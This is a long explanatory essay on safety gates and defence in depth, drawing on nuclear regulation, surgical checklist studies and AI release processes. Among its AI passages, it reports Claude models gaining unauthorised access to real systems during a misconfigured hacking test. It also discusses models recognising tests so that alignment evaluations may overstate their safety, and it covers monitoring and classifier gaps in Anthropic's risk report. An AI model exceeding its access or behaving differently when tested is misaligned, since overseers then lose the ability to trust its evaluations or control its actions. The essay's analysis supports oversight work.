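For each sequence, analysts estimate the radiation dose at the site's edge and compare it with a target that is stricter for more frequent events. They also add up the risks from all the sequences. The average risk of early death for people within a mile of the site should not exceed one in 2 million per year, and the risk of a fatal cancer for people within ten miles should not exceed one in 500,000.

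Applied to the unwanted withdrawal of a control rod, an objective tree asks whether the plant has a reliable and fast shutdown system. NEI 18-04 requires numbers. Suppose a withdrawal happens once in 50 years and the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two are independent, they coincide

0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.000002 times per year,

or once in 500,000 years. The withdrawal alone is an anticipated occurrence, but a withdrawal without shutdown is a beyond design basis event, and the analysts must show that its consequences are acceptable at that frequency.

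The guidance also sets targets for individual levels of defence. The second level should keep design basis events rarer than once in 100 years, and the third should keep beyond design basis events rarer than once in 10,000 years. Even if the design meets its numerical targets, the designers cannot rely on a single feature for everything, however robust it is.

A shutdown system achieves a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands only if people build it well, maintain it, test it and know how to use it. The assessment in NEI 18-04 therefore has a separate part for programmes, which covers quality assurance, maintenance, training, operating limits and the monitoring of actual reliability. People from several disciplines judge the layers and programmes together and record their reasons, and plant staff compare later changes with that record.

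These numbers depend on a model of the plant that includes only the sequences analysts put in. A new type of reactor also has little operating history for estimating failure rates. NEI 18-04 therefore calls for safety margins and an examination of the main uncertainties, which again requires judgement. So the quantitative test still needs a good inventory. The IAEA, in turn, accepts that a sufficiently broad and detailed probabilistic analysis can support the judgements in its trees.

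### Five claims behind one tick

A reviewer who ticks a layer may be making any of five claims. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

| Claim about the layer | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | Inspection of the system as installed | A design drawing or a contract |
| It works | A test in realistic conditions, including those of an accident | A demonstration in easy conditions |
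| It is strong enough | Measured performance that meets a limit fixed before the test | A good result with no limit to compare it with |
| It is independent | A search for common causes, and data on joint failures | Separate test results for each layer |
| It is still the version that was tested | A record that ties the test to an exact configuration, with all later changes | An undated certificate |

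A head teacher who sees "life jackets: yes" on a form can't tell from it whether the jackets will work. A jacket may float but be too small for a heavy sixteen-year-old. It may come from the same faulty batch as all the others, or have lost a buckle in June after passing its test in spring.

People often take a layer's existence for granted, although it sounds like the easiest claim to check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that one outside partner had built. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the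 released versions, which made isolation more important. Someone could have checked the isolation by trying to reach an outside address before the test began.

Anthropic's first search for these incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident in those transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

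A test of a layer is informative only if it resembles the conditions in which people will need the layer. Chernobyl's shutdown rods did enter the core, but in the conditions of the accident they initially increased reactivity. A further difficulty with AI models is that they may recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's evaluations as proxies, because nobody can place a model in every situation it might meet. The company combines fixed tests with observation of models in use and with AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

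OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production. A safety gate could therefore use the test to judge which of two models is safer, but not to estimate how often a model will fail in use.

A claim about a layer's strength needs both a measured number and its limits. Suppose a filter blocks all 30 harmful requests in a test. Even if those requests were a random sample of the ones it will face, its true failure rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. The tester needs about 300 requests without a failure to lower that bound to 1%. Attackers don't send random samples, though. They try one wording after another until something gets through, so the filter's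 failure rate against them may be much higher than in the test.

Evidence that layers are independent has to cover at least two of them together. A record of how both layers performed on the same demands is better evidence than a search for shared parts, which can miss a shared weakness. Testing teams often have this data but lose it by reporting only a separate success rate for each layer.

The last claim weakens with time, because a test may no longer describe the current system after somebody replaces a valve in a power station, or after an AI developer alters the instructions that accompany each request, connects a new tool or updates a filter. Long gaps can also go unnoticed. According to a cybersecurity blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous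 content. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. Monthly checks of what the classifiers covered would have given Anthropic about eleven chances to find it.

### What completed checklists did in surgery

Few industries have measured whether a checklist reduces harm. Surgery has, on a large scale, and two of the best-known studies reached different results.

Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, compared patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States, before and after the introduction of a 19-item checklist. Surgical teams paused to use it before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checked that any necessary antibiotics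 had been given, and counted sponges and instruments.

Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues (2014) did the same for a whole province in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, comparing the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
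| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by nearly half in the eight hospitals, but the fall in Ontario was small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Ontario ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have saved some lives there, but the data are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one in 2009.

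In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape thought the checklist had probably failed there because many teams did not really use it. Ontario required hospitals to report their compliance publicly, and they reported very high rates. But a nurse can tick a box while the surgeon is still scrubbing and nobody is listening. In Leape's view, patients benefit from the actions on the list, and a tick does not guarantee that anyone carried them out.

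The 2009 study gives this some support because the researchers also recorded what teams did. They tracked six safety measures, such as using a blood-oxygen monitor. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so care did change, but more than four in ten patients still missed at least one measure. The Ontario researchers had administrative records and could not observe what happened in the operating rooms.

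Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. Their death rate before the checklist was lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, although the mix of operations was different. In the 2009 study, the death rate clearly fell in the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

A more sceptical explanation is that the 2009 result overstated the effect. The study had no comparison group without the checklist over the same period, so other improvements could have contributed. Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that teams may have performed better because they knew researchers were watching. The eight hospitals had also agreed to take part and had local project leaders, whereas Ontario's hospitals were responding to a province-wide policy.

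These explanations are compatible, and the two studies cannot separate them. Leape's explanation has the most direct consequence for a safety gate. People can answer yes to "Has the team tested the shutdown system?" without looking anything up. If the form instead requires the date of the last test, the measured shutdown time and the name of the person who ran it, a false answer takes more effort and a later reviewer can check it.

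### Release conditions that must all hold

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes a safety gate for powerful AI models that puts several of these claims into one formal rule. Each candidate for release has a manifest, a signed file that lists the evidence for it. The model may go into service only if all of these conditions hold:

- The signatures are valid, and come from independent security and safety approvers.
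- The approval has not expired.
- No blocking problem remains unresolved.
- Access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval are all ready. Rollback means a return to an earlier approved version.
- The estimated risk is within its limit in each of six areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, violence, fraud, disinformation and harassment.

In logical form, with d standing for any of the six areas, the rule is

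release allowed = signed AND unexpired AND no blockers AND all five ready AND (risk in d ≤ limit for d, for every d).

The rule joins its conditions with AND, so failing any one of them keeps the model offline, however well it does on the others. Eslamimehr proves a corresponding theorem that stricter limits, a new problem, a lost safeguard or an expired approval cannot make an ineligible release eligible. The rule therefore meets the requirement in INSAG-10 that four good layers must not excuse a missing fifth.

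An average score does not have this property, as Eslamimehr's own test of ten models shows. The overall score gave 45% of the weight to safe handling of harmful requests and the rest to usefulness, helpful redirection and not refusing harmless requests. GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 overall and GPT-5 mini 0.87, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on harmful requests, with a harmful-compliance score of 0.033 against 0.024. A gate with a ceiling of 0.03 on harmful compliance would have stopped GPT-5.5 and passed GPT-5 mini. The samples were small, with 35 and 44 scored responses, so the result is weak evidence about the two models, but it illustrates how usefulness can hide a weakness in safety.

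In the same test, AI judges were supposed to score the responses, but only 449 of 1,588 attempts succeeded. Two versions of Claude Opus ended up with no scored response on chemical and biological harm. Eslamimehr therefore gave them no overall score, explaining that the judging was at fault and that the missing scores were not evidence that the models had failed. A gate should likewise record missing results separately from passes and failures. Otherwise it may approve a layer that nobody examined, or report that the layer failed a check that never took place. SAGE keeps a model offline when the required evidence is missing, without having to label the model dangerous.

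SAGE deals most thoroughly with the claim that the approved version is still the one in use. The manifest contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, its instructions, its tools and how requests reach it. A material change revokes the approval, and the developer must evaluate the system again and obtain new signatures. The approval also has an expiry date to account for risks that no change record shows, such as new methods of attack. These requirements would burden a company that updates its service every few days, and somebody must still decide which changes are material.

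The release rule does less to check that layers fail independently. Eslamimehr derives what a developer may claim about several detectors that watch for the same dangerous event. For independent detectors, and for detectors with a known common cause, the limits follow the same arithmetic as for the three layers that each fail one time in ten. If nobody knows how the detectors' failures are related, the developer may claim only the miss rate of the best single detector. For three detectors that each miss 10% of events, that is still 10%. The second and third may help a great deal in practice, but nobody has shown it. Eslamimehr wants manifests to include estimates of common causes and of how often pairs of detectors miss the same event. The release rule has no separate condition requiring these estimates, so a developer could meet it by entering risk estimates that assume independence.

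The readiness conditions have a similar weakness, because each is a yes-or-no answer that somebody vouches for. A signature proves who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the monitoring works. The gate would therefore also need the underlying test results. Without them, it could repeat Ontario's experience even if the file is signed.

Nobody has yet used SAGE to control a real release. Eslamimehr specified the signing, access and rollback services but did not deploy them. He checked the rule in a small mathematical model with eight states and eleven transitions. In that model, a release is active only when every prerequisite holds, and it becomes inactive after expiry or a material change. This is good evidence about the logic of the design, but testing whether the controls exist and work would require a running system.

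### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A major developer's actual safety argument looks less like a checklist. In August 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of its models. One part deals with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims or tendencies that its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims:

| Subject | Anthropic's claims |
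|---|---|
| What the models can do | They are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly |
| How the models behave | Expected harm from known misalignment is low; unknown, severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely; expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts is low |
| What the safeguards achieve | They are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known or limited to some contexts, and somewhat likely to do so if it is unknown and pervasive |
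| Whether the analysis is complete | The threat modelling is sufficient; the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low |

The claim about threat modelling serves the same purpose as an objective tree, since the other claims cover only the routes to harm that Anthropic identified. Anthropic deserves credit for making completeness a separate claim that reviewers can dispute.

Some monitoring happens after the fact, when automated systems read records of what models have done inside the company. Other safeguards can stop an action, including isolated environments, blocking classifiers, reviews of proposed code changes and protection of the files that contain the model. Monitoring after the fact can limit harm that develops slowly but cannot undo irreversible harm, so Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

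Independence matters to the evidence as well as the safeguards. Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" verdict on unknown, pervasive misalignment with four lines of argument:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately adversarial training make it somewhat unlikely.
- An examination of the training that the models actually received also makes it somewhat unlikely.
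- The alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

The combined verdict is stronger than any of the four, which is reasonable only if the four would not all be wrong for the same reason. They could all be wrong if models recognise when they are being tested. Such models could pass the alignment assessment, and earlier models could have passed theirs in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges, among the limitations of its case, that this awareness may be more common than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may find errors but is hardly an independent check on an argument about Claude models.

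Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's report for METR, an outside reviewer, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low (its previous report had called it "very low", according to ai.rud.is). Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to safeguards or to training for good behaviour. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

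The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. Limited capability does reduce risk, and a gate decision about one particular model may take it into account. But it is a poor substitute for a protective layer, because nobody maintains it and developers aim to make each new model more capable than the last. If Anthropic approves a stronger model because the previous one was safe with the same safeguards, it credits those safeguards with safety that may have come from the previous model's limited capability. A developer could avoid this by recording the main reason for each gate decision and checking whether it still holds for the next model.

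METR's reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Companies have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, but readers of the public version could not have corrected for the difference, because that version did not describe the examples.

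Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal report, so they assessed Anthropic's account of its safeguards and did not test the safeguards themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and its feedback led METR to make only minor changes, which did not affect the conclusions. The published review was critical, but Anthropic could have stopped it, and a gate that counts outside review as a layer should take that into account.

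METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review concerned the danger that AI greatly speeds up AI research. METR received extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

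METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for models as of 15 July. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a level of capability meant to prompt further precautions. This is hard to judge partly because, as ai.rud.is reports, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can barely distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

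## How the order of questions can skip a layer

Evidence about a protective layer is useful at a safety gate only if somebody looks at it before the decision, and that can depend on the order of the questions. The order is harmless in a true checklist, but in a flowchart it can determine whether a system with a missing layer goes into service.

### Order in a checklist

When every item on a checklist must pass, the verdict depends only on whether any answer is "no". Reordering the items doesn't change the answers, so the verdict stays the same.

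The order of questions does affect how long a review takes, because reviewers can stop at the first "no". Suppose a paperwork check takes one hour and fails one case in five, while a test of the shutdown system takes ten hours and fails one case in ten. With the paperwork first, the average review takes 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 hours. With the test first, it takes 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 hours. The same cases fail either way. Stopping at a "no" leaves later questions unasked, but this can't cause a bypass failure because the system stays out of service.

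The proof assumes that a question gets the same answer no matter when someone asks it. People don't always answer consistently, since a reviewer who has just ticked nine items may look less carefully at the tenth.

### Order in a flowchart

In many flowcharts, the first question that matches a case settles it. Suppose the head teacher's form for the lake trip has two such questions:

- Is the water at the jetty less than a metre deep? If so, approve the trip.
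- Are there too few life jackets? If so, refuse it.

If a trip matches neither question, the head approves it. The four possible trips then have these outcomes:

| Trip | Depth question first | Life-jacket question first |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow jetty, enough jackets | Approve | Approve |
| Shallow jetty, too few jackets | Approve | Refuse |
| Deep jetty, enough jackets | Approve | Approve |
| Deep jetty, too few jackets | Refuse | Refuse |

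Order matters only for the trip with a shallow jetty and too few jackets, because it matches both questions and they lead to opposite outcomes. The same reasoning applies to a flowchart of any length. If a case matches some questions that lead to approval and others that lead to refusal, the first one it matches determines the verdict. If all the questions it matches lead to the same outcome, their order doesn't matter.

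Comparing the verdicts from the two question orders is not enough to find a bypass failure. A trip with a shallow jetty and enough life jackets is approved in either order, but when the depth question comes first, nobody counts the jackets.

A "yes" to the depth question is an early exit, an answer that ends the review with approval before anyone asks the remaining questions. A release path is a sequence of answers that leads through a gate to approval. When the depth question comes first, this form has two release paths: "shallow", and "not shallow, enough jackets". For every trip with a shallow jetty, the life-jacket question is a shadowed question, one that is never asked because an earlier answer has already settled the case.

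A gate is free of bypass failures if and only if every release path examines every required layer. If a path omits a layer, every approval on that path is a bypass failure. A checklist where every item must pass has one release path, with "yes" to everything, so it meets the criterion as long as the list includes every required layer.

The criterion covers only required layers, so it allows exemptions. If the whole lake is at most knee-deep, the children may not need life jackets. But the depth at the jetty doesn't establish this, because the canoes will leave the jetty. An early exit is safe only if the answer that triggers it proves that the skipped layers are unnecessary. Meeting the criterion also doesn't guarantee good examinations, since reviewers can still overlook a rotten jacket.

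### A thousand updates

Early exits are common because they save a lot of work. Many gates begin with a screening question that decides whether a case needs the full review. The San Onofre nuclear plant in California used a screening question for its replacement steam generators.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 updates a year to a system and first asks whether each one is minor. Staff class 800 as minor and approve them at once, and the other 200 get a full review. Staff are wrong about 40 of the 800, and ten of those 40 lack a required layer. Assume that a full review always finds a missing layer, and that a truly minor update cannot affect one. The company could instead give every update a full review before anyone considers whether it is minor:

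| | Classification first | Full review first |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 200 | 1,000 |
| Bypass failures | 40 | 0 |
| Approvals with a layer missing | 10 | 0 |

The company's record looks good even when classification comes first. Of the updates staff class as minor, 95% are minor, and 790 of the 800 quick approvals have every layer in place. A manager who inspected 20 of those approvals at random would have a more than 75% chance of finding nothing wrong.

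Doing the full review first requires 800 extra reviews to prevent ten faulty approvals. If each review takes five hours, preventing one faulty approval takes 400 hours. That is excessive if the missing layer protects against a misspelt menu, but easily justified if it protects against deaths.

The company could also check the required layers for all 1,000 updates first, then classify the updates and fully review only the 200 larger ones. If the layer check takes half an hour of the five-hour review, the rest takes four and a half hours per larger update. The total would be 500 + 900 = 1,400 hours, compared with 1,000 for classification first and 5,000 for full review first. This would catch all ten faulty updates, because every release path would include the layer check.

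Assuming perfect checks favours full review, since reviewers with five times as many cases may become careless. Suppose that 20 of the 200 larger updates also lack a layer, and that reviewers with only those 200 cases miss one fault in 20. Classifying updates first then lets through 11 faulty ones, made up of the 1 that reviewers miss and the 10 that skip review. Reviewers who examine all 1,000 updates face 30 faulty ones, so they do worse only if they miss more than 11, or about 37%. The surgical checklists in Ontario suggest that people can tick boxes without checking much, but reviewers would have to become far more careless for full review to do worse here.

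Some early exits have a better justification than someone's opinion that a change is minor. Clark and Rowland (2021), in *Safety and Security Defense-in-Depth for Nuclear Power Plants*, describe one for digital equipment. Analysts run the plant's risk model assuming that a component, such as a pump, always fails. If this makes little difference to the risk, they can argue that the pump's digital controller doesn't need an extensive cybersecurity evaluation. It doesn't matter how an attacker might disable the pump, because the analysts have already assumed that it fails.

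The argument works for one pump at a time. As Clark and Rowland point out, digital connections could let one attack affect several components, so analysts need to include all the connected equipment when they define the system. Otherwise, each component could pass the screening separately even though losing them together would be serious.

### An accident chart used as a review

A flowchart can be correct for one purpose and cause bypass failures if somebody uses it for another. In 2005, the IAEA published a chart of the logic of defence in depth, which shows how an accident unfolds:

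| Level | If its provisions succeed | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plant operates normally | An initiating event occurs |
| 2 | The plant recovers and returns to normal operation | An accident that the design allows for occurs |
| 3 | The consequences stay within the limits of the design | A more severe accident occurs |
| 4 | The containment stays intact, and any release is limited | A significant radioactive release occurs |

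Level 5 follows a significant release. In an accident, it is right to call on each level only when the one before it has failed. If the automatic limits at Level 2 bring the reactor's power back to normal, there is no accident for Level 3 to control.

The IAEA uses the chart to explain the concept, not to review plants. Reviewers use the IAEA's objective trees, which cover all five levels. ÚJV Řež, a Czech nuclear research company that worked on an update of the method in 2018, specified that the provisions must be in place at all five levels "at any time".

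Suppose a reviewer at a safety gate followed the chart but asked "Is this level sound?" instead of "Did this level succeed?" The review would end at the first "yes". A reviewer satisfied with the quality of construction would approve the plant without looking at the shutdown system, the containment or the evacuation plans.

If Level 1 was unsound, the reviewer would go on to Level 2 and approve the plant if Level 2 was sound. Reviewers would reach Level 5 only after finding the first four levels unsound, so the worst plants would get the most thorough reviews. The chart would also break both rules in INSAG-10, by allowing a plant to operate with a level absent and by allowing good accident management at Level 4 to compensate for known defects at the earlier levels.

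The two questions differ because "success" in the accident chart records what happened in one event. Calling a level sound is a prediction about many future events, and even a sound level sometimes fails. Suppose something challenges a plant once a year, and each of the first four levels fails one time in 100. If the levels are independent, all four fail once in 100 million years. At a plant where only Level 1 works, a significant release happens about once in 100 years. A reviewer who stopped after Level 1 would approve both plants on the same evidence.

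### The emergency procedures at Three Mile Island

Order also matters when people choose between procedures in an emergency. The choice can work like a flowchart, where people take the first procedure that matches, though it isn't a safety gate because nobody is approving a release.

The emergency procedures at Three Mile Island were event-based. Operators had to identify the accident by comparing what they saw with lists of symptoms, and then follow the procedure for that accident. The accident that began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 was hard to identify, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

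A relief valve had stuck open at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. A light in the control room showed the valve as closed. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and more than a third of the coolant system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes.

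*Adequacy of TMI-2 Emergency Procedures* (Michelson, 1979) explains that two procedures could have applied. The procedure for pressuriser failures fitted the symptoms well. The relief valve's discharge pipe was hot, pressure and temperature were high in the tank that collects the discharge, and pumps had automatically started injecting emergency cooling water. Since the relief valve appeared to be closed, operators could reasonably have blamed one of the safety valves beside it.

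The procedure for a loss of coolant was a worse match. It described a falling water level in the pressuriser, which happens when a main coolant pipe leaks. But when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, the level there rises even while the core is losing water.

The pressuriser procedure called for operators to control the pressuriser's water level by adjusting the emergency injection. The level was high, so following the procedure meant reducing the water supply to a core that was becoming uncovered. Michelson did not know which procedure the operators thought they were following, but their actions in the first two hours closely resembled this one. According to Three Mile Island Alert, the accident would have remained minor if the operators had left the injection pumps on. The pumps were a working protective layer, and the procedure that best fitted the symptoms led operators to restrict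 it without first checking whether the core was covered.

Eytchison (1979), in *Technical Assessment of Operating, Abnormal, and Emergency Procedures*, a staff analysis for the President's Commission, found several faults that made the wrong choice more likely:

- The instructions for a stuck-open valve were in the pressuriser procedure, although they belonged in the one for loss of coolant.
- The loss-of-coolant procedure did not explain that coolant could be escaping even if some of the listed symptoms were absent.
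- Operators had to verify that there was a small leak, but the procedure gave no method for doing so.
- The procedure for a turbine shutdown noted that the relief valve would open, but did not require anyone to check that it had closed again.

The foreword to an official investigation had claimed that the emergency procedures were adequate to prevent serious consequences if carried out as planned. Michelson found this hard to accept because the operators' actions closely matched the procedure that fitted their instrument readings.

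But choosing the other procedure might not have saved the core. According to Eytchison, the loss-of-coolant procedure also required operators to restrict the injection to protect the pumps, no matter how severe the accident was, and did not warn them to keep the core covered. A separate operating procedure forbade them to let the pressuriser fill and made no exception for emergencies. Eytchison assessed 15 procedures and judged four inadequate, including those for pressuriser failures and loss of coolant. The need to identify the accident first was therefore one cause among several, and asking the questions in a better order would not have corrected the bad instructions.

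### Procedures that begin with symptoms

After the accident, plants adopted symptom-based procedures, in which operators respond to the reactor's condition before they know what caused it. The NRC's *Task HF4*, part of its work on plant procedures, was meant to let operators control a disturbance without first diagnosing the event behind it. The IAEA likewise advised that procedures should guide operators from the beginning of any event, so that they needn't spend time diagnosing it. A draft review plan from the NRC (2002) also calls for steps in a sequence that works before anyone has identified the accident.

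The training material in Seabrook Training Center's *Emergency Response Procedures* (1984), written for operators of a plant in New Hampshire, explains how this works. Operators monitor six critical safety functions, which protect the barriers against a release of radiation:

| Priority | Function | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | The chain reaction has stopped |
| 2 | Core cooling | The fuel is not overheating |
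| 3 | Heat sink | The steam generators can carry heat away |
| 4 | Integrity | The coolant system is not under dangerous stress |
| 5 | Containment | Conditions in the containment building are within limits |
| 6 | Inventory | The reactor has the right amount of coolant |

Each function has a status tree, a small flowchart that ends in a colour. Green means the plant is fulfilling the function, and yellow means it isn't fully doing so. Orange calls for prompt action and red for immediate action. In the core-cooling tree, for example, a temperature above 1,200°F (about 650°C) at the top of the core leads to red. The inventory tree uses the water levels in both the reactor vessel and the pressuriser, so a full pressuriser is not enough for green.

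An answer in one of these trees can still make later questions unnecessary, but only questions about the same function. Operators must still check core cooling after a green result for subcriticality. The six trees therefore work together like a checklist. Operators check all six functions, and the order affects which problem they deal with first. The designer of a safety gate could use the same structure by giving each protective layer its own flowchart and requiring a satisfactory result from every one before approval.

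The status trees are also independent of the event-based procedures, which Seabrook kept, so operators who have misidentified an accident can still discover that the core is too hot. According to the training material, the trees and their attached responses are generally not enough to bring a plant to full recovery, and operators need event-specific instructions to do that.

The technical report *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* concludes that procedures based on functions or symptoms can be effective in theory, but raises the concern that quite different accidents may share symptoms, so the same response may not suit them all. Diagnosis is therefore still useful, but keeping the core cool shouldn't have to wait for it.

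### Blank answers and strong layers

A form can look like a checklist and still let reviewers skip a layer. The rules "approve if every answer is yes" and "approve unless an answer is no" give the same result if "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. They differ once the form allows "unknown", "not applicable" or a blank. A form with nine "yes" answers and one blank fails under the first rule and passes under the second.

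Counting "not applicable" as a pass also increases the number of ways to get approval. If a form lists five layers and a reviewer may answer "yes" or "not applicable" for each, 2⁵ = 32 combinations of answers lead to approval. The reviewer examines all five layers in only one of them, and in another answers "not applicable" to all five.

Sometimes a layer is unnecessary, such as when a trip involves no water. The reviewer should then have to record why, in enough detail for someone else to check. This counts as examining the layer, because the reviewer has considered what it protects against and whether that harm can occur. An answer of "unknown" is different, because it gives no reason to think the layer is either present or unnecessary.

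The safe default is to treat an unknown as a reason for more scrutiny. Clark and Rowland describe an American scheme for classifying nuclear equipment in which equipment already designated as safety-related stays in the strictest class unless somebody can justify a lower one. A missing analysis therefore leads to extra work instead of less protection. Eslamimehr's SAGE treats missing evidence just as cautiously. Analysts can overlook an unknown if they count on a safeguard before assessing the hazard, as happened at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground nuclear waste repository in New Mexico.

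A reviewer may also accept one strong layer in place of the rest. Few gates have a written rule that one good layer is enough, but reviewers can follow such a rule without noticing, because an impressive containment makes questions about the cooling system seem less urgent. The NRC's glossary, which Clark and Rowland quote, rules out relying on any single layer alone, "no matter how robust". The evidence that a layer is strong is also likely to be weak, since few layers have a test record long enough to show that they are very reliable.

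The reactor pressure vessel is an exception because the IAEA accepts extra precautions for it in place of independent levels. A gate can allow for this with a separate release path that lists these precautions as required items. Reviewers then have to examine the steel, the inspection records and the margins before approving a vessel that has no backup.

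## Screening questions that exempt a change from review

A reactor pressure vessel can have its own release path because specialists have considered it individually. Nobody can do that for every valve, computer code and procedure at a power station, so the United States has a general rule for deciding which changes the NRC must approve in advance. The rule is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 50.59 for short. It dates from 1962, and its present criteria from 1999. (The US Energy Department has an equivalent process for its own nuclear sites.)

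### Three stages and eight criteria

The rule compares each change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses that show it is safe. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, an operator needs a licence amendment before making a change that alters the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. The operator also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

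1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
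7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the safety report describes

Replacing one method with another counts as a departure unless the NRC has approved the new method for the intended application.

Few changes get as far as these criteria, because industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000 puts two other questions in front of them:

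| Stage | Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Does the rule cover this activity? | The review ends here, though other rules may apply. Maintenance leaves at this point, including replacement with an identical part | Go on to screening |
| Screening | Could the change harm a function that the design relies on, the way the plant performs or controls it, or the analysis that shows it works? | The review ends, and the operator may proceed | Go on to evaluation |
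| Evaluation | Does the change meet any of the eight criteria? | The operator may proceed, but must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months | The operator must obtain a licence amendment first |

The evaluation works like a true checklist because a single "yes" sends the change to the NRC. A "no" at either earlier stage ends the process before the evaluation.

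*NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, examines how the rule was used at San Onofre. It reports that operators nationwide carry out about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year, or about one evaluation for every 95 screenings.

The answers to the screening questions determine who reviews a change, not whether it is safe. Under the guidance, the operator should have established by engineering analysis that the change is safe before the process begins. A change that leaves the process early should therefore still have had the operator's own design checks, but the NRC does not carry out a licence review of it.

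### How San Onofre answered the questions

Units 2 and 3 at San Onofre began commercial operation in 1983 and 1984. Each had two steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of tubes and boils the water around them into steam that drives a turbine. The tube walls are also a protective layer, because they keep radioactive water out of the steam. By 2004 the original generators were deteriorating. The operator, Southern California Edison, ordered four replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

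Edison had wanted a design that would need no licence amendment. *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (Dean, 2015), the NRC's reply to a petition from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, summarises the group's complaint about a specification that required the supplier to justify installing the generators without prior NRC approval. The NRC staff saw nothing wrong with that. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) points out that the guidance lets operators redesign a change so that it stays within the criteria, and that a change within the criteria keeps the public adequately protected. This reply is fair if the screening questions were answered correctly, but the people who answered them had a contract that favoured one result.

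The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. They also had a different tube alloy and redesigned anti-vibration bars, which hold the tubes steady. Edison's answers were as follows:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the rule apply? | Yes, because the new generators were not identical to the old ones |
| Do the technical specifications have to change? | Yes, for tube inspection and repair and for peak pressure in the containment after an accident. The NRC approved those amendments in June 2009 |
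| Does anything screen in for evaluation? | Yes, three changes in methods of calculation |
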